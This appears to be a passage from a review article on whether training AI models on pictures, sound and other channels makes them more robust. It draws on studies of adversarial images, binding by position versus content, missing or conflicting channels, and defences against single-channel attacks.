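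Their best evidence came from training sets that look mislabelled. For example, the researchers altered a picture of a dog until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes two such sets. In one, the wrong labels were random, so only the fragile patterns in a picture predicted its label. In the other, the visible contents also predicted the label, but misleadingly, as when every dog is labelled "cat". Networks trained on these pictures still classified ordinary ones with some success, so they must have learned something useful from the fragile patterns. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), such patterns can account for much, if not all, of a network's high accuracy on some standard image collections.

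That paper also distinguishes two kinds of fragile pattern. Some occur alongside features that people use, as a fine grain in the pixels might occur with fur. Others are accidents of the dataset, such as a mark left by the camera that took most of the dog pictures. The second kind fits especially well with the idea of shortcut learning in neural networks, the subject of an influential 2020 article by Robert Geirhos and co-authors. For example, if nearly all the cows in a training set stand on grass, a program can do well by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach.

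Researchers have not settled why adversarial images fool neural networks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* argues that some exploit blind spots in one particular network rather than patterns in the data. If so, better data would remove some failures but not others. Both explanations apply to networks that learn from pictures, so visual input alone does not prevent brittleness.

This is weaker evidence against the need for several senses, because an ordinary image classifier has only one channel and can't check it against another. Adversarial images are also a harsher test than most rewordings, because someone has searched for the most damaging change. But current chatbots that accept both text and images also make mistakes on slightly altered questions, as GPT-5.2 did on a reworded olympiad problem.

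### Where CLIP's robustness came from

CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, seemed to show that a second input channel helps. OpenAI trained it on pictures paired with captions, moving the vectors of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. CLIP stayed unusually accurate on kinds of pictures that other image classifiers often mislabeled.

Classifiers that do better on ordinary pictures usually do better on unfamiliar ones too, and researchers must allow for that when they measure this advantage. They plot accuracy on unfamiliar pictures against accuracy on ordinary ones and fit a line. If classifiers that score 75% on ordinary pictures typically score 60% on sketches, a new classifier that scores 75% on ordinary pictures and 70% on sketches is 10 points more robust than its ordinary accuracy would predict.

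CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in its captions, training method and pictures, any of which could have produced the advantage. Fang and colleagues (2022) tested these differences separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They ruled out the size of the training set, the captions and the matching of pictures with captions as the main explanation. Robustness changed substantially when they replaced ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with YFCC, a large collection from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They concluded that the choice of training data matters most, and that captions help mainly because they make it easy to assemble a training set.

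*Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) cites this work for the view that the diversity of the images matters most, but still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. It agrees that researchers have to control for the training data before drawing conclusions. The same problem arises when a text model trains on images, because the images usually come with new captions, questions and answers, any of which might improve the model.

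### Text-only models that grew steadier

If brittleness came mainly from missing senses, more or better training on text should do little to reduce it. Reasoning training offers one way to check this. In Bedi and colleagues' medical test, models trained to reason at length lost less accuracy when the familiar answer was removed. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking before answering let models use facts they could not recall directly. Neither improvement required a new sense during the test, although some of the models had also trained on images. A stricter test would give the same reworded questions to one text-only model with and without reasoning training.

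Successive generations of a single text-only model family offer a rougher comparison. *Seeing to Generalize* (Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues, 2026) tests how well Qwen models, made by Alibaba, retrieve information from long lists. Given statements such as "John lives in Mumbai" and "Orange is liked by John", a model has to say where the person who likes oranges lives. It must first identify John as that person, then find where he lives. The list contains everything needed to answer, so the model needs no knowledge of the world.

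The next table shows average accuracy over lists of different lengths, with up to 400 statements of each kind. The image-trained models are vision-language models from the same generations, and they also received only text in this test.

| Generation | Text-only | Image-trained | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | 0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | 5.4 points |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | 15.3 points |

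The text-only models improved by 17.6 points from Qwen2 to Qwen3, slightly more than image training added to Qwen3. The text-only Qwen3 also did better than the image-trained versions of both earlier generations. Alibaba's changes between generations therefore made models considerably better at handling long lists, even without image training.

However, an average over list lengths mixes competence with robustness. A newer model could score higher because it is better at the task, even if its accuracy still fell just as fast as the lists grew. Long lists also test unfamiliar cases rather than rewording. The comparison is therefore evidence that text-only models have kept improving, but it cannot show that they are no longer brittle.

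The last column is evidence that images help. Buzeta and colleagues say that the vision-language models did consistently better, though the difference for Qwen2 is much smaller than the standard errors of about 1.5 points. The difference for Qwen3 is far larger than those errors could explain. On an easier version that asked directly where a named person lives, all six groups averaged above 93%, which left little room for improvement.

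### How training on pictures changed a text model

Commercial models differ in too many ways for such a comparison to explain why images help. Buzeta and colleagues therefore trained their own small 12-layer transformer on a task they could present in words or in pictures.

In the text version, the model might read "red circle, green triangle", followed by "circle → item A, triangle → item B" and the query "red". To reach the correct answer, item A, the model has to find which shape is red and then which item goes with that shape. In the picture version, images of the coloured shapes replace the opening list, and the rest stays as text.

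In the experiment, the model first trained on text alone, with at most eight objects in a list, until it answered every question of that size correctly. It then trained on pictures, which passed through an image-processing network whose parameters stayed fixed. Finally, it trained on a mix of 80% text questions and 20% picture questions, still with no more than eight objects. The researchers repeated this from four random starting points with each of three image-processing networks, producing 12 image-trained models.

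They then tested the models on text questions with up to 32 objects. On lists longer than any in training, the text-only models averaged 37.2% and the image-trained models 69.5%. Random guessing would have scored about 6% with 16 objects and 3% with 32. The text-only models had therefore learned something, but their perfect scores on short lists did not show how badly their method worked on longer ones.

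Buzeta and colleagues studied binding, which is how a model keeps track of which things belong together. A model that binds by position might register that red came first and then look up the first shape, while one that binds by content looks for the shape that goes with red, wherever it appears. Both methods give right answers on short lists, but a model that has only learned to locate eight positions can't reliably locate the twentieth.

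The researchers distinguished the two methods by copying internal states from one run of the model into another. Suppose the first list is "red circle, green triangle", the second is "green triangle, red circle", and the query is "red" both times. The researchers copy the state from the second run, where red comes second, into the first. The model will then give the item that goes with the triangle if the state amounts to "use the second object", but will still give the item that goes with the circle if it amounts to "use what goes with red".

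In the final layer, the text-only model bound almost entirely by position, while the image-trained model bound mostly by content. Binding by position was therefore a shortcut, and it failed on longer lists. The image-trained model kept binding by content after text questions returned, although binding by position would again have worked for those questions.

Buzeta and colleagues hypothesize that pictures broke the shortcut because a red circle can appear anywhere in a picture, so its location gives no clue to the answer. One test would be to train on pictures that always put the first object in the top left corner, the second beside it and so on. If the hypothesis is right, the shortcut should remain.

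### How much of the gain needs pictures

The image-processing networks also made the model's input much longer. A picture divided into a 14-by-14 grid becomes 196 tokens, whereas eight coloured shapes take 16 words. The image-trained model might therefore have handled long lists better because it had more practice with late positions.

To check this, Buzeta and colleagues inserted noise tokens between the objects in the text. The tokens carried no information, but they moved the objects to later and less regular positions. The next table shows average accuracy on lists longer than those in training.

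| Training | Without noise tokens | With noise tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% | 57.5% |
| Text and pictures | 69.5% | 83.6% |

Training with noise alone raised the text-only score by 20.3 points, about 63% of the 32.3 points that pictures alone added, so a large part of the improvement was available without pictures. Pictures and noise did not have exactly the same effect, though, because pictures still added 26.1 points when both models had trained with noise. That gain is more than three and a half times its standard error, if the reported errors are independent. The 12-point gap between noise alone and pictures alone is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors.

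Pictures and noise also had different effects inside the model. Pictures changed its main binding method. With noise tokens, the text-only model still bound mainly by position, though it used content somewhat more. Noise seems to have helped the model's binding method, whichever it was, work over longer inputs.

Pictures produced a sounder way of handling text that lasted after most of the pictures had gone, but this needn't mean that senses stabilise understanding. The task doesn't depend on what red looks like, and the right answers would be the same if "red" and "circle" were nonsense syllables. Buzeta and colleagues think the pictures helped because position stopped being informative, and text can be arranged to have the same effect. They ask whether artificial text with similar irregularities would produce binding by content without pictures. If it did, the lack of pictures would have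 caused the brittleness only in the sense that pictures are one of several possible remedies.

The image-trained models also went through more training stages, including one with a much smaller set of colours and shapes, and the noise control did not repeat that sequence. A better comparison would be a model trained on text for just as long and in the same stages.

Buzeta and colleagues looked for the same change in the Qwen models by measuring the ratio of binding by content to binding by position.

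| Generation | Text-only | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 1.383 | 1.499 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.218 | 1.282 |
| Qwen3 | 1.819 | 2.463 |

The ratio was higher after image training in every generation, and both the ratio and accuracy rose most in Qwen3. All three text-only models already relied more on content than on position. Buzeta and colleagues think this may be because ordinary writing is much less regular than their artificial lists. The text-only Qwen3 had a higher ratio than the image-trained Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, so a model can move towards binding by content without training on images. The ratio does not fully explain accuracy, since Qwen2 had a higher ratio than Qwen2.5 but did slightly worse on the retrieval task.

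### Likeness to people

Some studies often cited in this dispute test whether images make a model's word representations more like people's. They do not test whether the model's answers hold up when the input changes, and a close match to people's representations is little evidence of robustness.

Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, used 320 nouns to compare small models built on BERT. People had rated the nouns on 48 aspects of experience, such as vision, hand action and unpleasantness, and 36 other people had read them in a brain scanner. The researchers correlated the similarities between nouns in each model with those in the human data, as Fodor and colleagues did with sentences.

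The closest comparison is between SimCSE, which had further training on a million Wikipedia sentences, and MCSE, which had the same training plus 83,000 captioned pictures. SimCSE's correlation with the experience ratings was 0.52 and MCSE's was 0.45. The original BERT scored 0.53, and CLAP, a model trained on sounds and their captions, scored only 0.03. The text-only models also matched the brain data better than their image-trained counterparts, although the gap was smaller for the more concrete words.

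This is some evidence against the view that pictures bring a model's concepts closer to human experience. But the models were small by current standards, and the added training was for whole sentences, which Bavaresco and Fernández suggest may have weakened some information about single words. They also didn't test the models on reworded questions or unfamiliar cases, so the study can't show whether pictures make a model more robust.

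Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) got a more favourable result with larger models in *Grounded Concreteness*. They compared Meta's text-only Llama 3.1 models with their Llama 3.2 Vision counterparts, and asked the largest of each kind to rate how concrete words are. A concrete word names something people can perceive, as "apple" does and "justice" does not. The vision model's ratings were closer to people's, especially for concrete words, though this too measures likeness to people.

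In *Grounded and Well-rounded*, Mickus, Zosa and Paperno (2023) had earlier tested whether a different kind of input changes a model's predictions at all. They trained models to write English captions from other English captions, Chinese captions, video, or some combination, then compared groups of models with nearly equal accuracy. Models with the same kind of training made the same predictions more often than models with different training. But when all the models received only English captions during the test, a pair with the same training agreed more than a mixed pair in only about 52% of comparisons, where 50% would mean that training made no difference. The experiment shows that extra channels, which here included a second language as well as video, can slightly change how a model handles text, but not that the change is an improvement.

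### Accuracy on ordinary written questions

The best-controlled of the older comparisons found little benefit from adding video or pictures. Yun, Sun and Pavlick (2021), in *Does Vision-and-Language Pretraining Improve Lexical Grounding?*, studied one model trained on videos with transcribed speech and another trained on captioned pictures. They compared each with a model trained on exactly the same words without the video or pictures.

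One of their tests was PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about physical tasks, such as whether to remove the gloss from furniture with steel wool or a cotton ball. In the most flexible version of the test, video raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.7%, and pictures raised it from 58.6% to 61.7%. The words from the videos seem to have helped at least as much as the videos themselves. The matching model trained only on transcripts scored about 2 points higher than the original BERT, and adding video raised the score by another 1.3. Tests of sentence structure and of phrases such as "sharp knife" showed no meaningful difference.

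These models are now of mainly historical interest, and the video model had learned from cooking programmes, which cover few of the tasks in PIQA. But both models in each pair were trained on the same text, so a difference between them could not come from the captions. Newer comparisons often don't rule this out.

Roy and colleagues reported much larger gains on seven sets of written questions, including PIQA. The smaller Llama model scored 68.0% without image training and 77.5% with it, while the larger one scored 78.8% without it and 85.5% with it. The advantage grew as the words in a question became more concrete, as one would expect if pictures had taught the models about things people can see and touch.

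There is good reason to doubt that pictures produced these gains. The smaller text-only model scored 35.3% on PIQA, where guessing between two answers would give about 50%. Bad luck cannot explain so low a score on 1,000 questions. The model may have struggled to answer in the required form, much as scoring methods made some models look brittle in Hua and colleagues' study. Leaving out PIQA reduces the smaller pair's gap from 9.5 points to about 7. Because PIQA is about physical actions, it may also account for part of the larger advantage on concrete questions.

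The way Meta built the vision models raises a more serious doubt. *Llama 3.2* (2024) explains that Meta added layers to carry information from images into the existing language model. While training these layers, Meta deliberately left the language model's parameters unchanged to preserve its abilities with text. If later training did not change those parameters either, both models in a pair would process a written question with the same language model, and training on pictures could hardly have improved it.

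Meta also describes later rounds of training to make the models follow instructions, without saying whether these changed the language model. But Roy and colleagues used versions without instruction training for the seven question sets. They did find differences between the paired models' internal states, so something about the models or the way they ran must have differed. Until it is clear what differed, the accuracy figures are weak evidence for an effect of sight.

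It is also unclear whether one of their internal findings extends to another model family. In the Llama models, image training strengthened the tendency to spread attention more widely for abstract words than for concrete ones. For a Qwen2 pair, the paper's discussion of limitations reports a successful replication, but its appendix reports no significant gap and calls this a negative result. None of the seven question sets tests whether a model's correct answers stay correct when the question is changed, so higher scores show greater competence but not necessarily greater robustness.

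### Using what text has already taught

Knowledge of categories is a better test. Anyone who understands that a scene contains a dog should also be able to say that it contains a mammal, and a model might learn this from text alone.

Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, show that such knowledge can extend to images. They connected a text-only language model to an image-processing network that had never trained on text, and trained only the connection between them. The training questions were about specific things, such as "Is there a sparrow in this image?", and never paired a picture with a matching category word such as "bird". The combined system could still recognise a bird at better than chance level, so it must have drawn on what the language model had learned from text.

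This worked only when the pictures formed sensible groups. The system could still recognise birds when the researchers swapped the pictures of different birds, so that "cardinal" went with eagles. When they paired bird names with unrelated things, such as bandages and hummus, performance fell to chance. The language model's categories could therefore be used in a new channel, as long as things in the same category looked alike. The experiment tested an unfamiliar case rather than a reworded question, but it makes it harder to argue that knowledge learned from text must be too unstable to use elsewhere.

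*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing whether training on images makes answers to written questions more consistent. The researchers compared seven text-only models with the vision-language models built from them. Each model read a description of a scene, such as a dog on a yellow surfboard, and answered questions about it. The researchers then replaced "dog" with broader words such as "canine", "mammal" and "animal". They chose scenes in which the broader word fitted only the original object, so the right answer stayed the same.

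Qin and colleagues added four versions of each question with an unrelated word, such as "fruit", to catch models that answer yes to everything. A model passed only if it answered all five versions correctly, which random guessing would achieve about 3% of the time. They also calculated how often a model that passed with the original word passed again with a broader one, such as "mammal" for "dog". This measures robustness almost directly, although the two words are not synonyms and the model must also have learned how they are related.

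The vision-language model did better in six of the seven pairs. Yet when the researchers asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs did about equally well. The models in each pair also arranged category words internally in nearly the same way, with a correlation of at least 0.95. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images mostly left the models' knowledge unchanged but helped them apply it. On this reading, the text-only models had much of the underlying capacity but sometimes failed to use it in a task.

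That is some of the best evidence that training with pictures can make a model steadier when it later receives only text. It also counts against the idea that the text-only models failed because they never learned what the category words mean. If they already had that knowledge, it is unclear why image training helped them use it.

Qin and colleagues suggest that visual likeness may be part of the answer, since a radish looks like other root vegetables but a fish doesn't look much like other vertebrates. The vision-language model they examined did better on categories whose members look alike, with an estimated effect of 0.52, compared with 0.23 for its text-only counterpart. But the standard errors were 0.19 and 0.17, so the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

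The improvement may also come from practice with words. Vision-language models train on captions and on questions about pictures, and Qin and colleagues' test asks questions about descriptions of pictures. When they removed the descriptions to check whether the models had memorised the answers, most models did little better than chance. But the models could still have benefited more generally from answering many questions about scenes. To test this, researchers could train a matching text-only model on the same captions and questions, as Yun and colleagues did, and then replace "dog" with "mammal". If the text-only model did as well as the image-trained one, the added text would explain the improvement; if it still lost more right answers, the pictures would.

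## Whether extra channels protect a system when one fails

Training on pictures may make a model more robust when it later reads only text. Supporters of adding input channels also argue that when a system is using several channels, the working ones should make up for one that fails. Researchers have tested this by altering, removing, or damaging a channel, or by making it contradict another. Systems trained only with every channel working usually performed poorly, even when the remaining channels contained the answer.

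### An altered channel

If an attacker alters one of a system's three channels, the system should be able to rely on the other two. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, tested this on three systems, in what they believe was the first experiment of its kind. One identified the action in kitchen videos from ordinary frames, images of motion, and sound. Another detected cars, pedestrians and cyclists on the road using a camera picture and two depth maps, one made by a laser scanner and the other calculated from a pair of camera views. The third used film reviewers' words, voices and faces to predict whether they liked the film.

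The attack is a small change, δ, to one input. Let f be the system, y the right answer, x_i the input under attack, and x_−i the other inputs, which the attacker leaves alone. L measures how wrong the system's answer is. The attacker looks for

δ that maximises L(f(x_i + δ, x_−i), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. For frames in the kitchen videos, it was 8 steps on a 256-step brightness scale. For text, the attacker replaced one word per sentence.

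The next table shows results for ordinary systems, which combined features from the three channels and trained only on unaltered data. The fifth column shows results for separate systems that Yang and colleagues trained on the two sound channels alone. The last column shows the effect of their remedy.

| Task | Altered channel | No attack | Under attack | Altered channel left out | Under attack, with remedy |
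|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions | Frames | 30.2 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 16.8 |
| | Motion | 30.2 | 0.0 | 23.8 | 22.1 |
| | Sound | 30.2 | 0.0 | 25.6 | 22.1 |
| Finding cars | Camera picture | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 | 85.1 |
| | Laser depth map | 93.5 | 1.6 | 93.2 | 87.8 |
| | Camera depth map | 93.5 | 3.6 | 92.8 | 89.8 |
| Film reviews | Sound | 79.8 | 56.9 | 78.6 | 73.2 |
| | Video | 79.8 | 51.2 | 73.4 | 69.9 |
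| | Text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 69.8 | 66.1 |

The figures for cars are average precision, and the others are percentages of correct answers. Scores for kitchen actions are low even without an attack because the system must choose among 126 verbs and 331 nouns. For film reviews, guessing would score 50%.

A system could still find cars almost as well without the laser map as with it, so the unattacked channels clearly contained enough information. But the ordinary system found hardly any cars when the laser map was altered. On the kitchen and road tasks, three channels gave little or no advantage over a single channel under the same attack. The attacker did not need to know how the system combined its channels or what the other two contained, because attacks designed against a single-channel model also worked on the combined one.

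When a system averages scores from its channels, one altered channel can outweigh two unaltered ones. Suppose each channel gives a score for "cut" against "stir", with positive numbers favouring "cut". The two unaltered channels each give +2 and the altered one gives −10, so the average is −2 and the system answers "stir". A majority vote would have chosen "cut". Yang and colleagues also tested systems that averaged scores, and the accuracy of these systems on kitchen actions fell to zero too. Averaging protects a system, or a person who averages sight and touch, only if no single channel can have too much influence.

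### Finding the input that disagrees

The remedy leaves the networks that process each channel unchanged and replaces the part that combines them. It works as follows:

1. Each channel's network turns its input into a vector, as before.
2. A new network compares the three vectors and gives four probabilities: one for each channel being the altered one, and one for all three being sound.
3. Four small fusion networks each combine the vectors differently. Three of them leave out one channel each, and the fourth uses all of them.
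4. The system adds up the four results, weighting each by the matching probability from step 2.

Suppose the comparing network gives a probability of 0.90 that the frames are altered. The fusion network that ignores the frames then has a weight of 0.90, so the altered frames can influence only the remaining tenth of the mixture.

Yang and colleagues trained the new parts by altering each channel of every example in turn and adjusting the networks both to identify the altered channel and to give the right answer to the task. They kept recalculating the attacks as the system improved, so that it learned to withstand an attacker who knew about the defence.

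The comparing network identified the altered channel 94% to 98% of the time on the road task, 86% to 95% for film reviews, and 73% to 89% for kitchen actions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how much information the channels share. The three views of a road largely show the same things, whereas the sound of a kitchen may reveal little about the motion in it, so it is harder to tell when one of them is wrong. The remedy did little harm to performance when no channel was altered. Precision for cars fell from 93.5 to 90.6, and the scores on the other two tasks rose slightly.

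Training on altered inputs was less effective without a separate network to identify the altered channel. Yang and colleagues compared their remedy with an earlier design that lacked this network but also trained on altered inputs and learned how much weight to give each channel. Under attack, the earlier design scored 42 to 57 on cars, while the remedy scored 85 to 90.

These attacks changed digital files, one channel at a time. Accidents may damage several channels at once. Two of the road system's channels come from cameras, so glare could spoil both, and the undamaged laser map might then seem wrong because it disagreed with them.

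### A missing channel

A missing channel should be easier to handle than an altered one, since it contains nothing misleading. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how nine designs handle a missing channel on three tasks: recognising hateful memes, judging whether a picture supports a sentence, and classifying X-ray examinations that come with text. They trained one version of each design on text and images and another on text alone, then gave both only text.

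The version trained on text alone did better in all 27 combinations of design and task. Its average advantage was about 3.3 points of F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100 that takes account of both false alarms and misses. The gap ranged from 0.03 to 15.5 points, and in half the combinations it was below 1.4. It was widest on the task of matching sentences to pictures, where it averaged 6.9 points. Here are three of the designs on that task:

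| Design | Trained and tested on both | Trained and tested on text | Trained on both, tested on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text and image networks joined by attention | 86.6 | 81.9 | 66.4 |
| BLIP-2, a vision-language model | 81.7 | 77.5 | 70.6 |
| CLIP, with its two outputs averaged | 76.6 | 76.5 | 74.2 |

Averaged over the 27 combinations, the version trained with images scored about 1.4 points higher than the text-only version when images were available and about 3.3 points lower when they were missing. As a rough guide, a developer who expects images to be missing more than 30% of the time would do better to leave them out of training.

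The scores for matching sentences to pictures need careful interpretation because nobody can tell from a sentence alone whether it fits a picture. A text-only model that scores 81.9 has probably learned a shortcut, such as a word that people often used when writing false sentences. Part of its advantage may come from learning such shortcuts more thoroughly. Sui and colleagues acknowledge this and report finding the same loss on other datasets without this problem.

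They attribute the loss to changes in the layers that mix text and images. Each layer responds more strongly to some directions in its input than to others, and training on both channels rotates these main directions away from those in the text-only version. In the first design in the table, the rotation was about 16 degrees in one of the mixing layers but only 2 degrees in the final layer. Across all 27 combinations, after adjusting for differences between model families, the size of the rotation had a correlation of 0.91 with the drop in a model's score when it lost its images.

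To test whether the rotation caused the loss or was only correlated with it, Sui and colleagues turned the main directions of one layer back towards those of the text-only version. On the sentence task, this raised the first design's text-only score by 8.1 points and CLIP's by 1.4, but BLIP-2's by only 0.01. The explanation is therefore most convincing for designs with a distinct place where the channels mix, and less so for vision-language models, the designs most like today's chatbots.

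A more basic reason for the loss is that these models had not been trained on examples without an image. Sui and colleagues retrained the three designs on examples both with and without the image. The first design regained 13.6 of the 15.5 points by which it had trailed its text-only version, CLIP regained 2.2 of 2.4, and BLIP-2 regained 4.4 of 6.9. Scores with the image present fell by only 0.5 to 1.4 points. Most of the loss was therefore avoidable, but only by training the models for that particular failure.

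### Sounds that do not match the picture

Two channels can also conflict when both are intact. In *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others* (2025), Chen, Chakka and colleagues collected 658 short videos in which the source of the sound is visible, such as a ringing church bell. They made a second version of each with the wrong sound, such as a dog barking. They asked models what was visible and, separately, what was audible. Both questions could always be answered because neither channel was damaged.

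| Model | Sight, matching sound | Sight, wrong sound | Hearing, matching picture | Hearing, wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9% | 95.3% | 60.4% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9% | 94.1% | 59.2% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 92.9% | 83.7% | 57.4% | 14.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 76.7% | 58.7% | 46.6% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, after extra training | 94.7% | 94.4% | 88.1% | 79.8% |

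The Gemini models could still identify what was in the picture, but they could seldom identify a sound that didn't match it. Much of their apparent ability to recognize sounds must therefore have come from the picture. When Chen and colleagues replaced the sound with silence, Qwen2.5-Omni still named the missing sound correctly 54.4% of the time, more often than when the sound was present. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may recognize sounds better.

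False text did more harm than a false sound. When the researchers put a wrong caption before the question, such as "Vehicle" for a scene without one, Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy on questions about the visual input fell from 76.7% to 37.8%. The visual and audio inputs agreed in this test, so a system that checked which input disagreed with the other two could have rejected the caption.

The extra training shown in the last row used 1,207 clips, each paired with its own soundtrack and with ten wrong ones. It taught Qwen2.5-Omni to answer from whichever channel the question mentioned, and raised its accuracy on mismatched sounds from 25.2% to 79.8%. But it also made the model much worse at using one channel as a backup for the other. When every frame was black, the original model identified the video's subject from the soundtrack 45.3% of the time. After the training, it did so 8.5% of the time.

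Chen and colleagues count that drop as an improvement because the model no longer claims to see things in a black picture. They are right if someone asks what the picture shows. But someone who asks whether there is a dog in the yard wants an answer from any channel that can provide one, and the original model's behavior is better for that purpose. Whether developers should keep a model's channels separate or let one substitute for another therefore depends on the question being asked.

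### Passages that contradict each other

Text and images can also conflict about a fact. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave 13 models two passages that supported different answers to a question, one as ordinary text and the other as a picture of text. They used only questions that a model had already answered correctly and consistently from memory, and both passages contradicted that answer. Following either passage was therefore a mistake, and the experiment measured which one influenced the models more.

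Let I be the share of questions on which a model gave the picture's answer three times out of three, and T the same share for the text's answer. The measure of preference is

G = 100 × (I − T) / (I + T)

G is 0 for a model that follows the picture and the text equally often, and 50 for one that follows the picture three times as often as the text. A negative G means the model follows the text more often. The next table gives some results from one of the two collections of questions.

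| Model | Picture first, then text | Text first, then picture |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +79.4 | +84.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | +1.8 | +63.4 |
| GPT-4o | +4.4 | −19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −69.0 | +73.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-34B | −81.6 | −85.7 |

Lee and colleagues call the preferred channel essentially arbitrary, since it depends on the model, the questions and the order of the passages. Swapping the order reversed the preference of 8 of the 13 models on one collection and 6 on the other. In 12 of those 14 reversals, though, the model favoured whichever passage came last, just before the question. The preference was therefore often predictable from the order of the passages, which is unrelated to how trustworthy they are.

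How a model processes images also mattered. In a simpler test with one passage at a time, Qwen2.5-VL leaned slightly towards pictures, with a G of +9.7. When the researchers divided its images the way LLaVA does, G fell to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9.

Telling models to consider both sources did not reliably help. The instruction made Qwen2.5-VL more balanced, but when the picture came first, it raised GPT-5.4's preference for the picture from +1.8 to +71.3. Extra training on conflicting evidence lowered Qwen2.5-VL's G from +73.8 to +52.0 in one order but barely changed it in the other.

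### The same fact in every channel

If redundancy protects a system, repeating a fact in several channels should at least not lower accuracy. In *Compose and Fuse* (2025), Wang, Hou and colleagues tested this with puzzles such as "Bob is curious; curious people are purple; what is Bob?" The rules were always in text, but the facts could appear as text, synthetic speech or a simple diagram. They tried six arrangements of facts on four open models with 5.6 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy for four of the arrangements. Guessing would score 25%.

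| Facts | Diagram only | Speech only | Text only | Spread over all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same fact in every channel | 81% | 80% | 96% | 91% |
| A different fact in each, any of which is enough | 86% | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| One useful fact, with irrelevant facts elsewhere | 65% | 75% | 94% | 70% |
| Three facts, all of them needed | 73% | 82% | 95% | 52% |

The models did better when the same fact was repeated across channels than with a diagram or speech alone, but they did best with only the text. Phi-4 Multimodal's accuracy fell from 96.6% with text to 84.1% when the diagram and speech repeated the same fact. The text still contained everything the model needed, so if it had used the other channels as backups, its accuracy should not have fallen. Giving the models different facts that each led to the answer did help.

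The models recognised the facts almost perfectly in every channel. Their accuracy rose substantially when Wang and colleagues asked them to list the facts first and then reason from the list. Their errors therefore came mainly from combining the channels while reasoning, rather than from reading them.

Accuracy also fell when the steps of an argument were split across channels. When the channels supported contradictory answers, Baichuan-Omni chose the diagram's answer 49% of the time and the text's 34%, although it was far more accurate with text. The tests used small models and artificial puzzles, so larger models may combine channels better. But the results show that redundant information can make a model perform worse.

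### Damaged channels

Faults in real equipment often degrade a channel without removing it. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 273 questions that came with text, sound, and pictures or video. They damaged these inputs in 14 ways, at several levels of severity, and tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

At the highest severity, deleting words, shuffling words and adding visual noise each lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average. Removing or muting parts of the sound lowered it by about 7 points, and reducing the resolution of the pictures lowered it by less than 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model on undamaged inputs, fell from 84.2% to 72.6% with words deleted and to 73.6% with visual noise. These drops were about as large as those of much weaker models.

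These figures probably understate the harm from some kinds of damage. Reviewers discarded pictures and sounds too damaged for people to interpret, including 83% of the most heavily covered pictures, so the ones that remained were probably easier. The figures for text are harder to interpret. Kang and colleagues say they kept the question fixed, but their illustration treats the question and its answer options as the text channel. If the damage affected the question's wording, a picture could not have replaced what was lost.

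In four models that Kang and colleagues studied more closely, accuracy with several damaged channels was seldom lower than with the worst of those kinds of damage alone. In all 14 models, heavy visual noise did more harm when the text was lightly damaged than when it was heavily damaged. Kang and colleagues suggest that a model may keep relying on text that still looks usable, and use the picture differently once the text is obviously spoiled, but they did not test this. If they are right, slight damage can be more dangerous than severe damage because it is harder to notice.

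A fall in accuracy also doesn't show how much the undamaged channels helped. To measure that, researchers would need to compare the result with the accuracy of the same model using only the damaged channel, and of one using only the undamaged channels. They could then tell whether a model that lost 11 points had been partly protected by its other channels or had made no use of them.

### Training on channels that overlap more

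Another way to improve protection is to train on channels that overlap more, as Ryan and colleagues did by adding image captions to the training text. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, they used a version of Williams and Beer's decomposition to choose which examples to caption, selecting those in which the image's unique information was the largest part. They avoided examples with high synergy because they expected captions to make the text in those examples more informative without increasing the overlap. On a collection of hateful memes, captions raised the estimated shared information in the training data by 319% and cut the image's unique information by about half. For open-ended questions, where they could not make these estimates, they captioned 25% or 50% of the examples.

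In the best case, errors caused by images fell by 38.3%, which would take 100 errors down to about 62. This suggests that overlap becomes useful when a model trains on it. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, gave models redundant facts without training the models to use them.

The method could also make a model rely more on text, because captions make the text a better guide to the answer. The model may then make more mistakes when the text is misleading. Models trained this way should also be tested on accurate pictures paired with false text, given how much harm a single false caption did to Qwen2.5-Omni.

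### What protection depends on

A system can recover only what its sound channels contain. In the attacks on three-channel systems, leaving out the altered channel gave a good estimate of this limit, and the network that looked for disagreement determined how close a system came to it. If d is how often the network finds the altered channel, A is the score with that channel left out, and B is the score of an unprotected system under attack, then one would expect a score of about

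d × A + (1 − d) × B

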